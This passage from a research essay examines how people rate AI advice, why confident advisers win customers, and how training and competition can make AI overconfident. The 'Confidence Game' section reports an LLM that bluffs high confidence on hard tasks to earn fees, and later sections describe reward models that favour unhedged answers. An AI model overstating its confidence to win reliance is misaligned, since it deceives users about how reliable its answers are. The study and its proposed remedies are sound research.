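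In one of the experiments, 812 participants also reported how confident they were in each answer. Half of them earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for answering "I don't know".

| | "I don't know" | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
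| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

People who could consult the AI answered correctly about a third to half as often as those who couldn't, and were much more confident in their answers. If the shares in the table refer to all six questions, participants playing for money lost about 38 cents on average with the AI and about 8 cents without it. In the other four experiments, "I don't know" made up 32% to 44% of responses without the AI and at most 8% with it. The last of these experiments displayed the AI's answer automatically, and the effect was just as large.

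Money made people somewhat more careful. In the experiment in the table, participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.4 when it was not, and they got more answers right. In the next experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before each question, money also made them say "I don't know" more often, but with AI available, the share of these answers rose only from 2% to 8%.

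Sensible delegation could explain the loss of "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants did not know that. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, people should answer if they think they are more than 50% likely to be right, so someone who expected the AI to be right on most questions should have answered. That expectation was plausible, since the researchers found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Where no money was at stake, participants lost nothing by guessing.

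The rise in confidence shows that people could not tell from the AI's answers that it was unable to handle these questions. If asked to rate the advice at that point, they would probably have called it useful, since they had gone from having no idea to being fairly sure. The experiments do not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions on which the AI would fail.

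### Asking people to pay

People lose nothing by giving an AI an inaccurate usefulness rating. Researchers can make them think harder about their answer by asking them to bid money. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did this with 577 people and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and used the tool; otherwise, they paid nothing and did not use it.

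Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. If it is worth 30 cents, someone who bids 40 may have to pay 35, and someone who bids 20 may be unable to buy it at 25. The bid decides only whether they buy, so bidding less cannot lower the price.

A person who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to succeed as often as before, would bid 50 cents times its share of successes:

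| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | 50 cents × share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids moved in the right direction, but by only 6 cents, while the simple calculation gives 20. Participants had good reason to be cautious because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, which took effort and could go wrong. The rules also capped bids below 50 cents. Ten attempts are a short record, so it was reasonable for participants to give some weight to what they already believed about AI.

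Anthis and colleagues also varied whether the tool failed on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage because people would find them more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the two groups' questionnaire answers about how much they expected AI to help them differed significantly (p = 0.036).

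The evidence is too weak to conclude that the failures changed what people said but not what they would pay for. Both measures moved in the same direction, and the questionnaire result was only just significant.

Bids also differ from ratings because a bid reflects what someone expects from the tool on the next task, including how well they expect to use it, whereas a usefulness rating is about advice they have already received. A person could find an answer very useful and pay nothing for another because they have no more questions. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right if the person doesn't know.

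### What one usefulness question can measure

A single question can be sensitive if people answer it after every piece of advice. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), participants in a time-critical task worked with one of two AI assistants that gave alerts, and marked whether the assistant had been helpful in each of 20 scenes. They marked one assistant as helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the other in 83.8%, and the gap grew during the session. On a ten-item questionnaire at the end, their ratings of the two assistants differed clearly on only one item, whether the assistant had told them what they needed to know.

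Averaging many ratings evens out random variation, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects all of them. If a confident tone adds 0.6 points to every rating, it adds 0.6 points to the average, however many ratings there are.

People's impressions partly reflect their results. In the board game described earlier, players' ratings of their own success had a correlation of 0.41 with their number of discs. If both roughly follow a bell curve, then of two players chosen at random, the one with the higher self-rating would have more discs about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People probably have less information for judging most advice than for judging a game in which they can see the board.

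Ratings may also predict whether people ask for advice better than they predict how people use it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could choose to see an AI's plan. At the end, they rated how much the AI had helped them make better plans. Those who gave higher ratings had asked for its advice more often, but the ratings did not clearly predict how closely people's own plans resembled the AI's once they had seen it.

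This experiment also shows how a single rating can hide a serious fault. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. Plans made with its advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans made without it. But only 15% of the plans made with advice included the removed step, compared with 30% of those made without. Participants could easily see that their plan had become longer and more detailed, but they had little reason to notice what was missing. Participants chose whether to ask for advice, so part of these differences may reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't. The researchers also relied on an AI model to score the plans.

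Similar gaps between impressions and results appear in other kinds of work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a study in which experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. It also cites an experiment on ways of making people think before they accept an AI's plan. The method that reduced over-reliance most was not the one participants found most helpful.

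How much a usefulness rating is worth therefore depends on what one wants to learn from it:

| Question | Value of a usefulness rating | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Was the answer clear and relevant? | Good evidence, since the user is the best judge | – |
| Did the person follow the advice? | Weak evidence | Their answers before and after the advice |
| Did it improve the decision? | Fair evidence if they could check the answer, otherwise weak | Known outcomes, compared with a baseline |
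| Was the AI's confidence calibrated? | Very weak evidence | A long record of answers and outcomes |
| Will the person do better alone next time? | Very weak evidence | A later test without the AI |

Even where usefulness ratings and benefit tend to rise together, the same increase in ratings can correspond to different increases in benefit. In the puzzle experiment, high confidence and a matching label went with similar gains in accuracy, but the increase in ratings was five times as large for high confidence.

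Ratings are safer for comparing two versions of an AI that answer the same questions and sound equally sure, because neither version then benefits from sounding more confident. They are also more informative when people give them after seeing the result. A programmer who has just run code suggested by an AI can judge the AI's advice much better than the person who has just taken the cough medicine. If that person rates the answer a 4, it probably means that the answer was easy to understand and settled their question, but it is almost no evidence that the two drugs are safe together.

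## What happens when AI products are chosen by perceived usefulness

A company with two versions of an AI adviser can ask users to rate both and keep the one with the higher average. The ratings from Fregosi and colleagues' puzzle experiment suggest which version would win. Suppose both versions are right half of the time. The first is highly confident when it is right and only slightly confident when it is wrong, while the second is highly confident every time:

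| Version | Usefulness rating (1–4) | Gain in users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence fits every answer | 2.21 | about 21 points |
| Always highly confident | 2.48 | about 17 points |

The ratings are the experiment's averages for matched and high-confidence advice. The gains follow from the earlier estimates of how often each kind of advice led people to correct or abandon an answer. The company would keep the second version, although it helps users less. It would also need little data to choose. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the company could detect a 0.27-point gap 80% of the time with about 215 ratings of each version.

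The illustration assumes that users never learn which answers were right, and that they keep rating confident advice as participants did in the experiment. The second assumption is doubtful. Participants saw the high-confidence label mixed with medium and low ones, which may have made it stand out, whereas users who see it on every answer may stop noticing it. If they ignored it completely, their ratings might fall to about 2.18, the average for all 20 puzzles, and they would rate the first version slightly higher. But if the label kept just over a tenth of its effect, they would still rate the second version higher.

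Whether the first assumption holds depends on the product. Users of a coding assistant soon find out whether the code runs, and confident advisers lose their advantage once people see them fail. Users who ask about medicines, investments or history may wait years to find out whether the answer was right, or never find out.

### Advisers who compete for clients

Human advisers have long faced the same incentive. In an early account of Price and Stone's experiments, Wake Forest University (2001) reported that two thirds of the students, given two financial advisers to choose from, would rather hire the overconfident one.

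Competition between advisers seems to make overconfidence worse. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) describes experiments in which advisers tried to sell their advice. In the first study they competed with other sellers, and in the second each adviser had a single customer. The advisers were overconfident in both studies, which helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had competitors. A third study found that competition had this effect even when some advisers were better than others.

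*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a 2009 Crossing Wall Street blog post that reprints a New Scientist report, describes what appears to be the same research in more detail. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains that advisers assigned probabilities to weight ranges, such as 70% to 170–179 pounds and smaller probabilities to other ranges.

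More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only take or leave a single adviser's advice. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence still mattered more to them than past mistakes. Overconfidence can therefore still attract buyers who see outcomes, at least over eight rounds.

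Gaertig and Simmons point out that advisers, like everyone else, tend to overrate their own estimates, but that some may also exaggerate deliberately because they expect to benefit. Van Zant (2021) notes that many researchers blame advisers' overconfidence on clients' failure to hold them accountable. An AI product can become overconfident without anyone intending it. If more confident versions get better ratings and the company keeps whichever version is rated higher, the product will become more confident with each comparison.

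Forecasters can benefit from exaggerating even when a fair judge scores every forecast. LeCompte, who reviews investment research, summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler in which competing forecasters rationally state extreme probabilities. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If one states 70% and the other 75%, the second wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The first would then do better to state 76%, and so on up to 100%.

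The length of the contest changes this result. If the two forecasters face many such events, the one who always states 75% beats the honest one only if more than 72.5% of the events happen:

| Events in the contest | Chance that 75% beats an honest 70% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 100 | about 30% |
| 1,000 | about 4% |

Exaggeration is a good bet on a short record and a bad one on a long record, provided that somebody keeps the score.

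### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse an AI agent that earns money whenever a user relies on it. The user has a task in each round. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent to do it, which may fail. Before she decides, the agent reports either high or low confidence. In the paper's numerical example:

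- a finished task is worth 1 to the user
- doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50, which leaves her 0.50
- delegating it costs a fee of 0.10, whether or not the agent succeeds
- the agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones

The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard, but the user doesn't. She should delegate if the chance of success, p, makes that the better deal:

p × 1 − 0.10 > 1 − 0.50, so p > 0.60

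More generally, with reward r, effort e and fee c, the threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r. If she always knew the truth, she would delegate easy tasks, for an average payoff of 0.75. She would do hard tasks herself, because delegating them would give her only 0.05.

Agents differ in honesty and ability. Honest agents always report the truth, while strategic agents report whatever earns the most fees. Able agents find 80% of tasks easy, and the others find 20% easy. The user starts with one estimate of how likely the agent is to be honest and another of how likely it is to be able. She updates both by Bayes' rule after each report and, if she delegated, after seeing whether the agent succeeded. When she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done.

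Strategic agents cannot settle into honest reporting. If the user believed every report, she would put a failure after high confidence down to bad luck, since the agent fails on 15% of easy tasks anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation when it failed. Her belief would give it a reason to lie, which would make the belief false. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is therefore never an equilibrium in the two-round game, except where reports make no difference to the agent's payoff. (In an equilibrium, each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the user's beliefs fit the agent's behaviour.)

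### When reputation restrains the agent

A strategic agent has no reputation to protect in the last round, so it claims high confidence whenever the user would act on that claim. In the first round, its choice depends on whether its reputation could survive a failure.

Suppose the user thinks the agent has a 50% chance of being honest and, independently, a 50% chance of being able. Even if every strategic agent claims high confidence on every task, a report of high confidence means a 62% chance of success, just above the threshold, so she delegates. If the agent fails, her belief that it is honest drops to 13%. Another high report would then mean only a 45% chance of success, so she would do the next task herself. Arghal and colleagues call such a reputation *fragile*.

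If she had started out 90% sure that the agent was honest, the same failure would have lowered that belief only to 57%. A high report in the next round would still mean a 62% chance of success, so she would delegate again. This reputation is *robust*. More trust in an agent's honesty makes it safer for the agent to deceive the user, so a strategic agent with a robust reputation bluffs on every hard task.

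With a fragile reputation, the agent has to weigh a fee now against a fee later. Let δ be the weight it puts on the present round and 1 − δ the weight on the next. A bluff on a hard task earns δ × 0.10, but has an 85% chance of failing and losing (1 − δ) × 0.10. Bluffing every time is worthwhile if:

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ), so δ > 0.46

A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It cannot stop altogether, because the user would then start to excuse failures again and bluffing would carry no penalty. Across nine combinations of beliefs that made the agent's reputation fragile, Arghal and colleagues found that patient agents bluffed on 14% to 93% of hard tasks in equilibrium. Once an agent is patient enough to bluff less, further patience changes how often the user forgives a failure but does not lower the rate of bluffing. Understating confidence can also be part of an equilibrium, but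 only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

Reputation discourages bluffing only at intermediate levels of trust, where the user trusts the agent enough to hire it but would drop it after one failure. She must also see the failure. The person who took the cough medicine relied on the AI without learning whether its answer was right, and an agent that advises such users can bluff without risking its reputation.

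In the model, the user also has a better memory than most customers do. Arghal and colleagues note that she could equally represent many anonymous users who share the same public information, for example through reviews. If users never pool their experience, each has much less information.

### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested whether an AI would behave this way by putting gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, in the agent's role. In the prompt, they described the model as a strategic and able agent, asked it to maximise its fees, and gave it the rules, the user's beliefs and its own true chance of success on the task. They tried 100 combinations of beliefs and patience, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each.

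The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where it knew that it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. In some cases, the theory predicts more bluffing. When the agent put most weight on the present and a strategic agent should have bluffed every time, the model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. In its stated expectations, the model underestimated how readily the user would delegate and treated robust reputations as if one failure could ruin them, which may explain why it bluffed less than predicted.

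The rate of bluffing depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 56% when the prompt asked the model to work out its expected payoffs before choosing a report, and ranged from 62% to 86% with four other versions.

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence, once when asked plainly and once as a player in the game:

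| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

Overconfidence doubled, but most of the increase came from a fall in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The last row is more worrying because it shows that the model's confidence predicted much less well which answers were right. In the game, 56% of its confidence figures were exactly 100%.

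Arghal and colleagues then calculated that, given the bluffing in the first test, a user who believed every report would lose, on average, 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Lost information accounts for 71% of that loss, and she could not recover this part even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed.

Information gets lost when an agent of low ability doesn't report its confidence honestly. For example, an agent might face 100 tasks, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard. If it claims high confidence on nearly all the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, it does so on about 65 tasks and would succeed at only about 36% of them. A user who knows this does everything herself and gains nothing from the agent, whereas honest reports would have let her delegate the 20 easy tasks for a total gain of 5. A user who believes the reports does even worse, because she gains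 5 on the easy tasks but loses about 20 on the hard ones.

These results show what one model did when researchers assigned it a goal. The prompt told it that a strategic agent's report need not be true, which comes close to permission to bluff, so the results don't show that the model would exaggerate in an ordinary conversation. The "user" was a formula that applied Bayes' rule perfectly, and real users might be easier or harder to fool. The percentages for lost gains also depend on the chosen fee, effort and success rates.

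### Training on people's ratings

A chatbot doesn't need instructions to maximise fees to become overconfident, because training can have the same effect. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A typical reward model gives each answer a score r, such that:

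chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters prefer answers that sound sure, right or wrong, the reward model learns that preference and passes it on to the chatbot.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, which measured people's reliance on different opening phrases, also tested a reward model. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with an added expression of certainty scored 0.82, and statements with an expression of doubt scored −1.86. By the formula above, an answer that scores 4.03 would beat one that scores −1.86 more than 99% of the time.

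The human choices the study examined showed a similar pattern. Raters disliked hedges but did not favour added certainty, choosing plain answers slightly more often than emphatic ones. Training on such choices should mainly teach a chatbot to stop hedging. That is enough to mislead users, who relied on a plain "I would answer it's" 68% of the time. However, models trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while models without it did the opposite.

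Reward models also favour high confidence when it is stated as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that every reward model it tested preferred responses with high confidence scores, to varying degrees. Models trained with RLHF stated too much confidence on all five question sets in the study, which included school mathematics and science.

Raters' working conditions may be part of the problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters who are short of time may go by superficial features, and that those who must choose while unsure may express no real preference. It recommends letting them answer "cannot judge". That would help with questions like the one about cough medicine, where a rater without medical knowledge can judge little except how the answer sounds.

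Developers can also have answers graded separately for honesty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) grades honesty by whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness, and distinguishes answers that say exactly what is uncertain from those that are vaguely unsure. But a rater who doesn't know whether an answer is correct can't reliably judge whether its confidence fits.

### Rewards for guessing and for honest confidence

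Developers can avoid relying on raters' preferences by training a model on questions with known answers, but they usually reward only correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that this encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. Tests that compare products by their share of right answers reward guessing in the same way.

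One solution is to take points away for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 60% chance averages −0.6.

Another solution rewards both correctness and calibration. The model states a confidence c with every answer and receives:

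reward = correct − (correct − c)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. If the model has a chance p of being right, its average reward is p² − (c − p)², which is highest when its stated confidence c equals p. With a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 if it states 70%, but 0.43 if it states 95%.

The first part of the reward is also needed because a model rewarded only on its Brier score could get a perfect result by deliberately giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. With the combined reward, this earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns p² on average. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves that a family of such rewards prevents this kind of manipulation. It also describes variants that favour too much or too little confidence, and reports that models trained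 with them tended to become overconfident or underconfident accordingly. Developers can therefore use the same methods to make a model more honest or to make it sound surer than it should.

Several methods for training calibrated confidence already exist. Arghal and colleagues cite *Rewarding Doubt*, a 2025 reinforcement learning method by Bani-Harouni and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) aims to make a model's wording match its uncertainty. The method uses another model to score how assertive each statement sounds from 0 to 1, and "almost certain" scores higher than "very good chance".

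Whether users would rate such a model higher or lower is still unclear. The closest evidence comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which compared an AI's unhedged messages with two hedged versions. One version hedged every wrong message and no others. People accepted 34% of the wrong messages in that version, compared with 59% when nothing was hedged, while their acceptance of right messages hardly changed (74%, compared with 79%).

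In the other version, the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty. It hedged 29 wrong messages and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points for the wrong messages it hedged and by 18 points for right messages overall, though neither change was statistically significant. These are acceptance rates, not usefulness ratings, but they suggest that hedging will be hard to sell until models can better detect their own errors. Imperfect hedging makes users doubt some good answers and may not protect them much from bad ones.

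### Customers, audits and published scores

Repeat customers can punish overconfidence if they see the results, but one customer learns slowly. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 110 answers to detect a gap of ten percentage points reliably. A hospital or bank that buys a product for thousands of staff could collect that many outcomes in a day if it recorded them. Large buyers can therefore choose products by their results more easily than individual users can.

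Independent auditors don't have to wait for outcomes, because they can use questions with known answers. A thousand questions would be enough to reveal the kind of exaggeration that succeeds in a short contest. But auditors have to test the product as customers get it. When asked plainly, gpt-oss-120b was overconfident by about 10 points, and an auditor who stopped there would have missed the further 10 points of overconfidence it showed in the game. Arghal and colleagues warn that a provider could use instructions hidden from the user to make a model exaggerate more.

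An audit that published only a calibration score would give a perfect score to Always-70, the adviser that states 70% on every answer. Audits should therefore also publish a measure of discrimination, or a combined score like the reward above. If buyers chose by the combined score, a provider would lose sales by exaggerating its confidence or by guessing.

Published scores may do little for individual users, because participants in the photograph experiment largely ignored an accuracy figure. The scores could still help if companies, app stores or regulators acted on them. They should also be free, since most people who had to pay for such information in Sah and colleagues' experiment never bought it.

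Calibrated products may also be able to compete on ratings if they express uncertainty as approximate percentages. Most people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments preferred an approximate percentage to a flat prediction. Users might therefore rate "about a 70% chance" higher than "I'm not sure". A product that gave 70% would still be at a disadvantage against a rival that gave 95% in the same cases, unless users could find out which product's percentages matched how often it was right.
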